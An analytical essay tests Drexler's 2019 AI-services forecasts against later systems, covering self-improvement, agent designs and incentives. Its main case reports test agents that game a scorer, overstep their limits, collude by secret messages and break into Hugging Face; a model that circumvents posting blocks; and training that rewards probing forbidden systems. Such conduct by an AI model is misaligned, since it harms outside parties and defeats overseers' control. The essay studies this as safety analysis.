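A finished Gemini model proposed changes to the code, an evaluator measured how well each version performed, and Google used an improved version in training. The weights of the model that proposed the changes stayed the same. The improvement benefited a later training process, which produces another set of weights. Likewise, a released model that writes training code, produces practice examples for its successor or grades the successor's answers affects the next model without changing itself.

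Drexler writes in section 30.3 that in a chain of improved implementations, 'the concept of "self" is at best ambiguous'. For example, calling two models Gemini makes them sound like one system that has been improved. They may share a developer and much of their training data and code, but the older model can keep running unchanged after the newer one is released.

Separate weights don't make the two models independent, however. If the older model wrote some of the newer one's training data, its mistakes and habits can pass into the newer one. Section 30.2 is right that a product need not inherit everything its producer contains, but developers have to work to prevent it. Claim 4 therefore gives less protection than it seems to against a fault that nobody has noticed. The successor could inherit the fault and still pass its tests if an earlier model with the same fault helped to write them.

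AlphaEvolve does modify one part of itself, the instructions in its own prompts, which it evolves. This self-modification is modest because people can read the instructions and go back to the originals. AlphaEvolve also shows that a system can get better at a job without changing its weights. It usually has better material to work from late in a run than at the start, and all of that improvement is in its databases.

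Drexler was wrong about a different part of claim 4, his expectation that ordinary services would not be "burdened" with an AI developer's tasks. Today the same Claude and Gemini models that help to develop AI also translate letters and answer questions about cooking. Drexler assumed that the ability to develop AI would be an extra that customers had to pay for and did not want. But much AI development is programming, and customers want models that can program, so the models sold to them can also help to develop AI.

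The main part of the claim has held up. OpenAI says that people decide what to deploy, which matches how the systems work. New abilities reach users mostly through new models, which the companies train and test before release. The model that does the development work and the model that is the product often belong to the same family, but they are still different systems.

### Learning on the job

*Continual learning*, in which a model keeps learning from its work after release, would challenge claim 4 more than anything in these three designs. People learn this way, and a research agent that did so could get better at diagnosing unstable training runs over a month of working on them. One participant in the 2023 dispute expected dangerous general agents to come from language models with this kind of learning added.

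How much it would change depends on where the learning takes place. An agent might write notes to itself and read them before the next task. Its weights would stay fixed, and someone could inspect the notes, although that becomes less practical as the notes grow. This differs only slightly from AlphaEvolve's databases and does not undermine claim 4.

A company could also collect the experience of all its agents, train an updated model on it, and test the update before releasing it. Drexler recommends this arrangement for self-driving cars in section 16, and it would work the same way for research agents, even if users might say that the model learns from its work. Monthly or even daily updates would be consistent with his services model as long as testing kept up. That would get harder as updates became more frequent, since a week-long test of a daily update would finish after the update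 had been replaced.

Claim 4 would fail if each agent changed its own weights as it worked. The system in use on Friday would no longer be the one the company had tested on Monday. That would be a serious loss for Drexler, who in section I.6 calls the chance to test stable products before release perhaps the most important advantage of keeping development separate. An agent employed in AI research would be working on AI in general, but the work would also change its own network, so the line between developer and product would disappear even if the agent never deliberately redesigned itself.

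The same change would make claim 3 partly true, because agents that learned separately would stop being copies of each other. After a year, an agent that had worked on data and one that had worked on chips would have different weights and memories, and probably different strengths. They would be much closer to the distinct systems of section 3.6 than anything in the three designs. But to get these specialists, the laboratory would have to give up the separation between learning and use that Drexler thought made specialists safe.

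## Why did the laboratories build agents?

Most of the laboratories' research systems are agents that run on general models. In claim 5, Drexler said that companies would have little practical reason to build general agents, so the test depends on why the laboratories built them. He misjudged the incentives if they did so because customers paid for agents or because agents did better research, but if they did so out of habit or vanity, he could still maintain that the practical incentives were weak.

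Drexler saw no reason to build an autonomous agent with goals of its own, but he did see a use for general agents. In section 13.5, he grants that general, intelligent agent services "are surely useful" and counts them among the AI services in his model. A general agent combines breadth, the ability to do many kinds of task, with discretion, the freedom to choose among them. A company can want breadth without discretion, and most of the reasons for building agents are reasons to want breadth.

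### What the laboratories say

The laboratories have said little about why they chose agents. But Stephanie Palazzolo reported in The Information in October 2025 that OpenAI had focused on coding partly because it wanted to build an automated researcher, since models that code well could also help with researchers' other tasks, such as running experiments.

Engineers who build agents have said more. Walden Yan of Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has explained his company's designs in two essays, and researchers at Google have published reasons for choosing one agent or several. But they discuss how to arrange agents and assume that developers want them. The other explanations are inferences, mostly by people outside the laboratories.

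### Acting and advising

Three years before the 2019 report, Gwern Branwen (2016) argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would win. The essay contrasts tool AIs, which only give people information, with agent AIs, which act. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it ranks possible routes and leaves the driving to someone else. Branwen was answering people who hoped that tools would be safer than agents and nearly as useful.

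His economic argument is that the person using the tool becomes the slowest part of the process. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. This is Amdahl's law, and Anthropic ran into it in code review. People can also make the results worse. In advanced chess, where players consult chess programs, people at first chose most of the moves. As the programs improved, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and people mainly just prepared the openings.

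Branwen also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, because an agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and when to use a tool. In AI research, an agent can run an experiment to test its idea, then use the result to choose the next experiment. He adds a proof that an agent need never do worse than a tool, because it can always limit itself to giving advice. He acknowledges that this assumes the agent has enough data to recognize when acting doesn't help. The proof also leaves out the harm an agent's actions could do.

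The economic argument has held up better than the argument about intelligence. A critic of the essay pointed out that language models get most of their ability from predicting existing text, which requires no action. A defender replied that in 2020 somebody had connected GPT-3 to a command line within weeks. Both points can be true, since people could have trained a model to predict text and then made it an agent because agents are more useful.

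Branwen's argument does not directly contradict claim 5, because Drexler never limited services to giving advice. The agent in the earlier example, which has until Friday to cut computation by a tenth, acts without waiting for anyone but is still task-focused.

The economic argument for automation also applies to choosing assignments. Once agents finish assignments faster than researchers can write new ones, choosing the next one becomes the slow step, and a company in a hurry has a reason to automate that too. Drexler replied that strategic decisions rarely need to be made in milliseconds. That is true of the few large decisions a research director makes, but a laboratory running thousands of agents also makes many small ones every day.

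### Training on tasks that end

Another reason is that reinforcement learning can train a model to do a whole task by rewarding success, without anyone judging the individual steps. For example, a laboratory gives the model a faulty program to repair and a computer to work on. The model reads files, changes the code and runs it, perhaps over hundreds of steps. Automatic tests then check whether the program works, and training adjusts the model's weights to make successful sequences of actions more likely. If separate components did the work, the laboratory would need a score for each of them or some way to divide the credit for the final result.

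Drexler expected this kind of training to produce focused skills for use in larger systems, because he doubted it could teach one system many unrelated tasks. Developers got around this problem by starting with a model that already had broad knowledge and training it on many separate tasks, each with its own test.

So this training method gives developers a reason to build broad agents, but not to give them discretion. It is best suited to producing agents that complete tasks assigned by someone else, because a task needs an end before anyone can score the result. Developers can score an attempt at "make this program pass its tests" within hours, but they might need a year to score an attempt at "improve our models", and could do so only if they agreed on how to calculate the score.

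*Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, gives an explanation that depends less on incentives. It argues that training models to be more effective also makes them more driven, so developers can't simply decide to have docile tools. If that is right, some agent-like behaviour is a by-product of training and would appear even if nobody wanted to pay for it. Drexler's reply to people who thought general agents were unavoidable addressed self-improvement, not ordinary training on hard tasks.

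### What gets lost between agents

Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, explains why a developer would keep a whole task within one agent. He imagines a coordinating agent that has to copy Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes, and assigns the background to one agent and the bird to another. The first agent misunderstands and draws scenery from Super Mario Bros., while the second makes a bird that moves wrongly. The coordinator then has to combine the two.

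Sending both agents the original request helps only a little, because neither can see what the other is doing, so they may still choose clashing styles. Every action involves decisions that nobody has written down, and agents working separately make them differently. Yan therefore recommends a single agent that does the steps in order and can see the full history. For very long tasks, he suggests adding a model that compresses the history.

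His essay gives a real example of developers merging two components. In 2024 many models were bad at editing code, so coding products, including Devin, often had a large model describe a change and a small model rewrite the file. The small model could make mistakes if the description was even slightly ambiguous. By mid-2025 a single model more often did both jobs. Drexler expected the advantages of specialised components to outweigh the difficulty of connecting them, but in this case the errors arose in the connection between the two models.

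Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason to expect such losses. Let *Y* be the correct answer to a question, *X* what one agent has read, and *M* the message it sends to another agent. If *M* depends only on *X*, then I(*Y*; *M*) ≤ I(*Y*; *X*), where I measures how much information one quantity gives about another. The message therefore can't contain more information about the answer than the first agent had read. A single agent that makes perfect use of everything it reads should do at least as well as a team with the same amount of reasoning.

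Tran and Kiela compared single agents with teams on questions that require combining several facts, using three families of models and giving both the same budget of reasoning tokens. Single agents matched or beat the teams. But Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when a single agent uses its context badly, and real models do not use their context perfectly.

Ten months after his first essay, Yan found a case of this. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, April 2026) reports that a separate reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin proposes, about 58% of them severe. The reviewer works best when it starts with none of the coding agent's history. Models tend to make worse decisions as the text in front of them grows, and the coding agent accumulates a lot of text over hours of work. A fresh reviewer can also question instructions that the coding agent simply followed.

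Yan now thinks that several agents can work well together if only one writes code while the others search, review or advise. He still sees little use of groups in which many agents write at once. He also reports gains from having Claude and GPT models consult each other, because some models are better at debugging and others at writing tests. This modestly supports Drexler's idea of differentiated services, although the models are all generalists.

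Some of the single agent's advantage may come from how laboratories have trained models so far. Yan says that agents working under a manager don't send it messages to relay to the rest of the team unless engineers arrange it, because their training never required them to. If laboratories start training models in teams, dividing work could cause fewer problems.

### One agent or several

Kim, Gu and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, ran the largest controlled comparison of single agents and teams in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 configurations. Each model worked either alone or in one of four kinds of team: agents that never communicated, agents that debated, agents under a coordinator, and a mixture of the last two. The single agents and the teams had the same tools, prompts and maximum total number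 of iterations.

| Task | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +80.8% |
| Searching the web | −35% to +9.2% |
| Office work with many tools | −11% to +6% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |
| Repairing software | −15% to −2% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% without communication, −19% with a coordinator |

Teams did best at financial analysis, where a coordinated team raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%. Several agents could search different sources at once. Agents that never communicated still raised the score by 57%, so most of the benefit came from searching in parallel. Teams did badly at planning in Minecraft because each step depends on the one before. A single agent could build a stone wall in three turns, while a team assigned separate agents to look up the recipe and check an inventory they could all already see.

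Software repair is the closest of these tasks to AI research, and every kind of team did slightly worse at it than a single agent. But each configuration attempted only 20 repairs, so differences of a few per cent mean little. Across all the tasks, teams tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent's success rate passed 45%. The statistical model behind that threshold explains only about 37% of the variation in results. The newest AI models it covers, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind those the laboratories use now.

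Teams also tend to use more computation, which can make them look better than they are. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies for this effect. A team beat a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times and combine the results, for example by majority vote. In one of the studies, single answers were right 67.0% of the time, debating agents 71.5%, and a simple vote among five answers 74.7%.

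Agents in a debate read each other's answers, so the debate uses more tokens than the same number of separate answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that a debate with *K* agents and *T* rounds uses as many tokens as *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r* separate answers, where *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one prompt and answer. If prompts and answers are equally long, two rounds among five agents use as many tokens as 20 separate answers.

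These experiments explain why a developer might keep a task within one agent, but they don't test Drexler's specialists. The teams consisted of general models, and Kim and colleagues varied how the agents communicated but not how developers had trained them.

### A project of twenty steps

Suppose a project has 20 steps, an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the project. Without a checker, the agent would complete about 36% of such projects (0.95²⁰).

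Now suppose that a separate component does each step, also with a 95% success rate, and that a checker catches 80% of failures and allows one retry. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988, and the project succeeds 79% of the time. This looks like a strong argument for dividing the work.

But components have to hand work to each other. Let *h* be the probability that a handover loses something the next step needs, and suppose the checker can't detect the loss. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.988(1 − *h*), which falls to the original 95% when *h* is about 3.8%. If *h* is higher, the unchecked single agent does better.

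| Arrangement | Each step | Whole project |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no checker | 95% | 36% |
| Components with a checker, perfect handovers | 98.8% | 79% |
| Components with a checker, 1% of handovers fail | 97.8% | 64% |
| Components with a checker, 3.8% of handovers fail | 95% | 36% |
| One agent with the same checker | 98.8% | 79% |

In the last row, a single agent with the same checker also finishes 79% of its projects. The whole improvement therefore came from checking, and dividing the steps only added the risk of a handover going wrong.

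Specialists could change the result by being better at their steps, as Drexler expected, but they would have to be much better. If 1% of handovers fail, each specialist needs a success rate of about 99% to match the single agent with a checker, which means making a fifth as many mistakes. Components do better if the checker can also catch lost context. If it has an 80% chance of catching the loss and the retry gets a fresh handover, components would still beat the unchecked agent until about 11% of handovers failed.

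In real projects, mistakes are not independent, and a retry helps only if the agent actually starts again. The agent that Kirgis and colleagues tested received sound criticism from its reviewers but added caveats instead of starting again. It is also unclear from Yan's figures what share of bugs his reviewer catches, because nobody counted the ones it missed.

Kim and colleagues' experiments also suggest that checking reduces the extra work caused by coordination failures. The researchers estimate that these failures multiplied the agents' work by 17.2 in teams without checks and by 4.4 in teams whose coordinator checked the results. The effect on outcomes was much smaller, with teams failing only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

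A checker is a separate component, so the example supports one of the divisions Drexler wanted, the one between proposers and critics. Laboratories have good reason to use a separate component to check the work, but much less reason to use a different component for each step of it.

### Customers and colleagues

Customers evidently want coding agents. Yan reports that use of Devin among Cognition's largest business customers grew about eightfold in six months, though the figure comes from Cognition, which sells Devin, and measures use rather than profit. *If Anyone Builds It* also says that laboratories make AI agentic because it makes business sense and users want it, but this is a critic's inference about the laboratories' motives.

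Claim 5 depends more on what customers buy than on how much they buy. Cognition's Devin proposes a set of changes to a program, and a person reviews them. Cognition also offers a managing agent for larger jobs, such as a feature that takes ten sets of changes or a week's work. Each of these jobs has a client and an endpoint, so demand for them is demand for services in Drexler's sense.

Agents also fit into work that companies have already organised for people. A software team uses written bug reports, shared code and a procedure for approving changes. An agent that can read and use a computer can take assignments in the same form as a human colleague. Before a company can use a set of narrow services, someone has to define what each one receives and returns, as engineers do when they write an evaluation function for AlphaEvolve.

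This is an inference, since no laboratory has given it as its reason, but it fits Drexler's own standard. In section 12.3 he says that the important properties of a service include the time, cost and human effort needed to acquire it. He did not consider that a broad agent might do better on those measures. The advantage may shrink as laboratories reorganise their work around AI, and it is not a reason to let an agent choose its own assignments.

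### Habit and prestige

Drexler gave a less flattering account in 2023. He knew of no persuasive argument that powerful, unitary agents were more valuable or safer than equally capable systems of task-focused agents. He wrote that intellectual and institutional inertia, convenient anthropomorphism and bragging rights did not justify the added risk.

Some of this fits how companies talk. "Intern" and "researcher" are names for people, and Palazzolo calls automated AI research a "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI. Prestige could well explain why a company announces a target date for an automated researcher rather than a percentage of tasks to be automated.

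Inertia explains the engineering less well, because developers changed their designs in response to what worked. They merged the two models that edited code because the handover between them kept failing. Yan advised against teams of agents in 2025 but adopted some within a year, when they began to work. Drexler also aimed his criticism at powerful unitary agents, and most of the agents in use are closer to the task-focused kind he preferred.

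### What the incentives favour

Claim 5 was wrong about breadth. In section 13.1 Drexler wrote that the rewards for compressing so many functions into one agent were "difficult to see". The rewards are now fairly clear. A single agent keeps the whole task in context, learns from the final result and can take on mixed work without a new interface for each part. Drexler conceded part of this in 2023, when he wrote that language models might make general agentic systems more directly accessible than he had thought.

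The claim has been more accurate about how much discretion agents are given. Customers assign the tasks, training requires tasks that somebody can score, and the experiments compare ways of finishing a given job. None of this gives a company a reason to want an agent that sets its own goals, let alone one that rebuilds itself. So far the incentives favour task-focused agents built on general models, which is compatible with much of the 2019 report.

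That could change because people pay for results, and some results have no natural limit. Branwen remarks that investors want money, not excellent advice about shares. A client who asks an agent to make as much money as possible has given it an open-ended goal, as Drexler feared in section 14.8. A laboratory that asks for the fastest possible progress in AI comes close to doing the same.

The pressure to save human time also has no obvious stopping point. Cognition's customers can now delegate a week's work instead of an afternoon's, and the agent makes more of the decisions as the tasks get longer. If OpenAI builds a researcher that chooses its own questions for the practical reason that waiting for people is too slow, claim 5 will also be wrong about discretion.

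## Did agents given bounded tasks stay within them?

If companies mostly want agents that finish assigned tasks, it matters a good deal whether the agents keep to those tasks. Drexler predicted in claim 6 that they will, because straying wastes computation and optimisation removes waste. He also thought that laboratories could isolate AI research from the outside world.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent had a bounded task, and none of the tasks included breaking into Hugging Face.

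### Limited ends and unlimited means

The argument about resources assumes that limiting an objective also limits the means of reaching it. Drexler acknowledges this difficulty in section 19.3, where he recalls a remark from around 1990 by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Minsky said that a machine whose only goal was to play the best possible game of chess could pursue it by turning everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Drexler replies in section 19.4 that for a task of bounded scope and duration, such far-reaching subgoals bring no net benefit and waste resources.

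That is a good reply when the intended method works, since a translation program doesn't need a second data center if it can already translate the sentence. But when the intended method fails, acquiring more resources may be the only way to succeed.

An invented example shows how training can encourage an agent to exceed its limits. Suppose training gives an agent 100 points for completing a task and deducts 10 for the computation used in a long search outside those limits. No permitted method can complete the task, so an agent that gives up scores nothing. If the search has a 15% chance of producing something that passes for success, it gains 15 points on average, or 5 after the deduction, and training will make such searches more common. A 20-point penalty for leaving the task would lower that average to −15. But if the developers notice only one such search in five, the expected penalty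 is 4 points, and the search still gains 1 point on average.

Section 8.4 requires a penalty for unintended effects, but the example shows that somebody also has to detect those effects during training, which gets harder as agents do more.

### The break-in

OpenAI describes the incident in a technical report of August 2026. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the test in an environment meant to keep the agents off the internet, and disabled some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

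The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages. Between 8 and 13 July, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. An internal research model did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators.

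The agents ran their own code on parts of Hugging Face's production systems, obtained some internal data and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, concluded the next day that its agents were probably responsible, and disclosed this publicly on 21 July. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

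METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read transcripts from about 1,300 agents, mostly with the help of AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

### What the agents were after

METR found that most of the agents seemed to be trying to understand how the test was scored rather than to find the answers. The first explanation, which Fortune (2026) reported in July, was that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the test. OpenAI still describes the episode in much the same way.

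Greenblatt reports that within about four hours the agents had a general cheat that would produce the right flag for any task. But they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its flag, so they spent days looking for ways to make a cheat look legitimate. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show how the scorer worked.

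The two explanations overlap, since some agents cited the search for particular solutions as a reason for joining. Under either explanation, the agents were trying to get a passing score.

METR found from the agents' written reasoning that they also recognised the attack was outside their assignment. A misunderstanding about the limits of the task therefore can't explain much of what happened. The agents' stated reasons for joining anyway were that the research would be useful to many of them and that they were inclined to help their "peers". Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began and were active during it, more than 90% quickly took part.

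### Effort and limits

Drexler expected that optimised components would have no time to "daydream about world domination", and the findings include no case of an agent using its access to pursue a long-term plan of its own. The agents worked hard to pass a test, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed to want to deceive people, as opposed to the automatic scorer. They stayed focused on the task, though they took actions far outside its limits.

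Some agents put their own tasks at risk for the benefit of the group, which an agent optimised only for its own task should not do. METR describes agents that volunteered for experiments likely to make them fail. Others looked for agents with little of their budget left and pressed them to take part. Some of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances and had nothing to lose. But one reasoned that it would learn nothing from its experiment while the others would benefit, and called the experiment "altruistic".

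The effort was also wasteful. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents were trying to fool, so the cheat they had on the first night would have worked. The days of research that followed and the attack on Hugging Face therefore added nothing to their score. In section 9.4 Drexler ruled out only activity that is both costly and irrelevant to the objective. This research was costly, and it was relevant only to a check that did not exist. He could fairly answer that the agents didn't know this, but then the pressure to economise removes only activity that a system believes is useless.

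### What training rewarded

The break-in happened during a test, when the models' weights were fixed. Claim 6 is about what optimisation does to a system, so the earlier training is better evidence.

OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that agents had probed systems they were not supposed to touch. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice website, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, gave itself powers it had not been granted, changed the time and received its reward. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs that led to the model behind most of the break-in. Cheating in general also rose. OpenAI also found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but the more serious cases rose sharply.

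Drexler predicted that stronger optimisation would strengthen the limits on a system. In these runs, more training weakened them, because the training rewarded results and often failed to penalise unacceptable ways of getting them. This training did not meet the conditions in section 8.4, so the mechanism he described may still work where developers do meet them. But the runs are strong evidence against his assumption that developers would routinely do so, because a leading laboratory with strong reasons to want well-behaved agents did not.

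OpenAI says they are hard to meet because developers often want an agent to find a shortcut that nobody thought of, and it is difficult to say in advance which shortcuts are clever and which are cheating. Race car designers don't have this problem because they know what counts as finishing the race.

### A research result that got out

The tasks in ExploitGym involve attacking software, so they may not be a good guide to how agents behave in ordinary AI research. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case closer to claim 6. A model built to work alone for long periods was attempting the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better schedule for reducing the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights.

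OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging system. The contest's rules called for submitting them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's rules and spent an hour getting past the restrictions that blocked it from posting there, whereas earlier models had given up when blocked.

The task was at fault for giving conflicting instructions, and a person might also have been unsure which to follow. But a person who found that access to GitHub was blocked would probably have asked. The restriction made clear which instruction OpenAI meant, but the model treated it as another obstacle to get past.

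OpenAI soon withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. The submission did little obvious harm and may even have helped the field, but it disclosed basic AI research against OpenAI's instructions and improved a competitor's result.

After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that checks whole tasks instead of single actions, and trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, which it had been bad at. It then restored limited access. The training on instructions modestly supports Drexler, because it suggests that a system can learn to respect limits when its training includes them. OpenAI reported no serious evasion of the safeguards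 in the several weeks after restoring access. It published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face.

Pausing was also the kind of human intervention that Drexler had in mind in section 24. OpenAI's later pause in some of its training is another example. In both cases people could still stop the work, but they did so after the agents had acted.

### Containment and task design

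A defender of the 2019 report could argue that OpenAI's agents misbehaved because they were given impossible tasks in a leaky environment. Good evidence supports both claims. No model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly fifty times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that had more room to reason were also more likely to join the discussion.

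The agents' environment also affected whether they stayed within their task. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often agents on the same test attacked systems outside it. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the agents ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get.

OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several chances to stop it, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the same kind of improvised message board. They decided they didn't need to stop the run. Drexler's model relies on monitoring to prompt interventions, and in this case the human response failed more than the monitoring did.

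Drexler had also allowed for something like this when he warned, in sections 11.7 and 14.8, that coupled components could behave in unintended ways. OpenAI had set up thousands of separate agents, each with its own task. Once they could exchange messages, they divided the work, appointed owners for shared files and developed signatures to prevent impersonation. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. The agents resembled a hurried organisation more than a single mind, since they also broke each other's rules and overwrote each other's work.

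Section 20.3 lists five conditions that make it easier for AI systems to collude. Most of them were present.

| Condition that helps systems collude | In the July incident |
|---|---|
| There are few of them | No, about 1,200 took part |
| Collusion works even if some don't join | Yes, most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the board |
| They are similar | Yes, one model did most of the work, and all the agents faced the same test |
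| They decide repeatedly and can see each other's actions | Largely, through messages that others could read |
| They all know this | Partly, since they knew of each other but sometimes confused identities |

Drexler thought developers could easily avoid these conditions for collusion by using diverse systems with different information. The incident seems to strengthen the case for that advice. But a laboratory that runs thousands of copies of one model is using similar systems by default. Drexler also expected large fleets of similar agents, but his safeguard against collusion depends on using systems that differ.

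Drexler's reassurance about emergent behaviour is weaker. In section 11.7 he expects developers to notice and avoid the architectures that produce it, but OpenAI had not chosen this architecture, because the agents built the connection themselves. OpenAI thinks the habit probably came from training in which agents worked together through an approved tool.

Better containment also leaves open what the agents would do if it failed. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company itself concluded the break-in was as much a failure of alignment, meaning the agents' tendency to act as people intend, as of security. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Containment is useful either way, but according to claim 6 the agents should have had no interest in escaping it.

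### Keeping research apart from the world

The defence also relies on the separation of research from the world, the part of claim 6 that held up worst. The monitoring Drexler describes in section 24.5 is meant to prevent "misbehavior mediated by R&D outputs", and he was thinking of a dangerous product that leaves the laboratory. The harm at Hugging Face came from testing a model, which is an ordinary step in developing one, and involved no product.

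OpenAI had tried to isolate that process from the outside world. But research agents need software packages, some need to read web pages, and OpenAI says its controls balanced security against usefulness. Each shared service was a possible way out. Stricter separation is surely possible, for example with a fixed software library on machines with no outside connection, and nothing in the incident shows that research would be impossible there. It would probably be slower and less convenient, a drawback that Drexler leaves out of his argument.

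Drexler also treated basic research as the safe part of AI development and thought that applications needed more care because they act on people. But at OpenAI, customers' agents had the protective instructions and reviews, while research workloads often ran without them. In this case, they were left out because the test was meant to measure the models' full abilities. As a laboratory hands more research to agents, more of its agents will work where safeguards have been weakest.

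### How much a few incidents can show

Claim 6 was wrong about the systems OpenAI built. Giving an agent a bounded task did not keep it within those bounds, and training made some kinds of violation more common. The evidence does not rule out a weaker claim, that optimisation would keep agents on task if developers penalised the right things and noticed when agents did them. Nobody has yet shown this at the scale of a frontier laboratory, although OpenAI's retrained model is a small step towards it.

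We can't estimate from these incidents how often research agents leave their tasks. The roughly 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents, but more than half of those that used the message board, and over nine in ten of those already on the board when the attack was under way. These figures also come from one unusual test, in which many of the tasks were impossible to complete. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. To estimate a rate for ordinary research, somebody would have to randomly sample the jobs that laboratory staff give to agents each day and count how many agents went somewhere they had been told not to go.

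## Did the model foresee more than its rivals?

Drexler's critics had warned for years that AI systems would exceed the limits people gave them, so the break-in at Hugging Face counts in their favour. Drexler's forecast could still be better than the alternatives, even if it was wrong in places. In 2019 the main alternatives were Bostrom's self-improving agent and a similar idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

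### Drexler's verdict on himself

In his 2023 retrospective, Drexler judged that his abstract model fitted current reality "quite well", even though language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated". The evidence for his judgment was strongest on recursive improvement. Developers were already using language models to write training data for other language models and to supply some of the feedback that trains them, and neither use required a model to modify itself.

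Drexler was most surprised that one general technology could provide so many services, and this led him to weaken two of his arguments about agents. He thought it "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut section 13's claim that a general agent would be more complex than a set of services. He also conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. This did more damage to his position, because his case that nobody needed general agents had rested partly on services being easier to build.

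Later events have undercut two of the reassurances Drexler offered in 2023. He thought there was less reason to worry about extensive reinforcement learning, because models could learn about the world from text without acting in it. Laboratories went on to use a great deal of reinforcement learning, and OpenAI found agents probing forbidden systems during that training. He also wrote that communication among models was "strictly optional". OpenAI had decided against it before the July break-in, but its agents communicated anyway.

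However, Drexler called the effect of language models on one of his arguments "far from reassuring", because a model that can imitate many human characters could readily imitate a dangerous agent.

### What he expected in 2023

The retrospective ends with some expectations, which Drexler stated without dates or probabilities. He had seen GPT-4 by then, so they are little evidence of his foresight in 2019, but they can be used to test whether the revised model works better.

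| Expectation in 2023 | Position by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Services based on language models spread, along with other AI for tasks such as protein design and robot control | Right, but few people would have disagreed |
| The best general systems use several models, even for work with language | Partly right; AlphaEvolve and Anthropic's research system do, but all their models are generalists |
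| The most versatile services interpret what people want and coordinate other models | Right |
| These services come to work like well-aligned general agents but are easier to monitor and control | Mixed; they resemble general agents more and more, but OpenAI's chief scientist expects one main method of monitoring to become less reliable |
| Failures are softer, because the systems' goals are bounded and spread out | Doubtful |
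| Misaligned people are the dominant threat | Undecided |

The most interesting expectation is that failures would be softer, and whether it held depends on what counts as soft. The attack on Hugging Face was far milder than an AI takeover, but few people would have called it a soft failure in 2023. iDNES.cz's *Bill Gates tvrdí, že šéfové technologických firem bagatelizují hrozbu umělé inteligence* (2026) remarks that by mid-2026 large AI companies were almost boasting that their systems had escaped from test environments and broken into other systems to finish a task. The remark is ironic and gives no figures, but it suggests that more than one company had the problem.

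No human attacker planned the July break-in, so the harm came from AI systems themselves. But one incident isn't enough to show which threat is dominant, and Drexler had also expected autonomously harmful AI to spread.

### What he has written since

Drexler has developed the model further in a newsletter, *AI Prospects*, where his June 2025 article *Orchestrating Intelligence* makes an economic case for specialists that the 2019 report lacked. The cost of training a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. The best amount of text also grows with the number of parameters, so the cost grows with the square of the model's size. The budget for one model with 500 billion parameters could therefore pay for 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion each. The 100 models would together have ten times as many parameters as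 the large one, and the 10,000 would have a hundred times as many.

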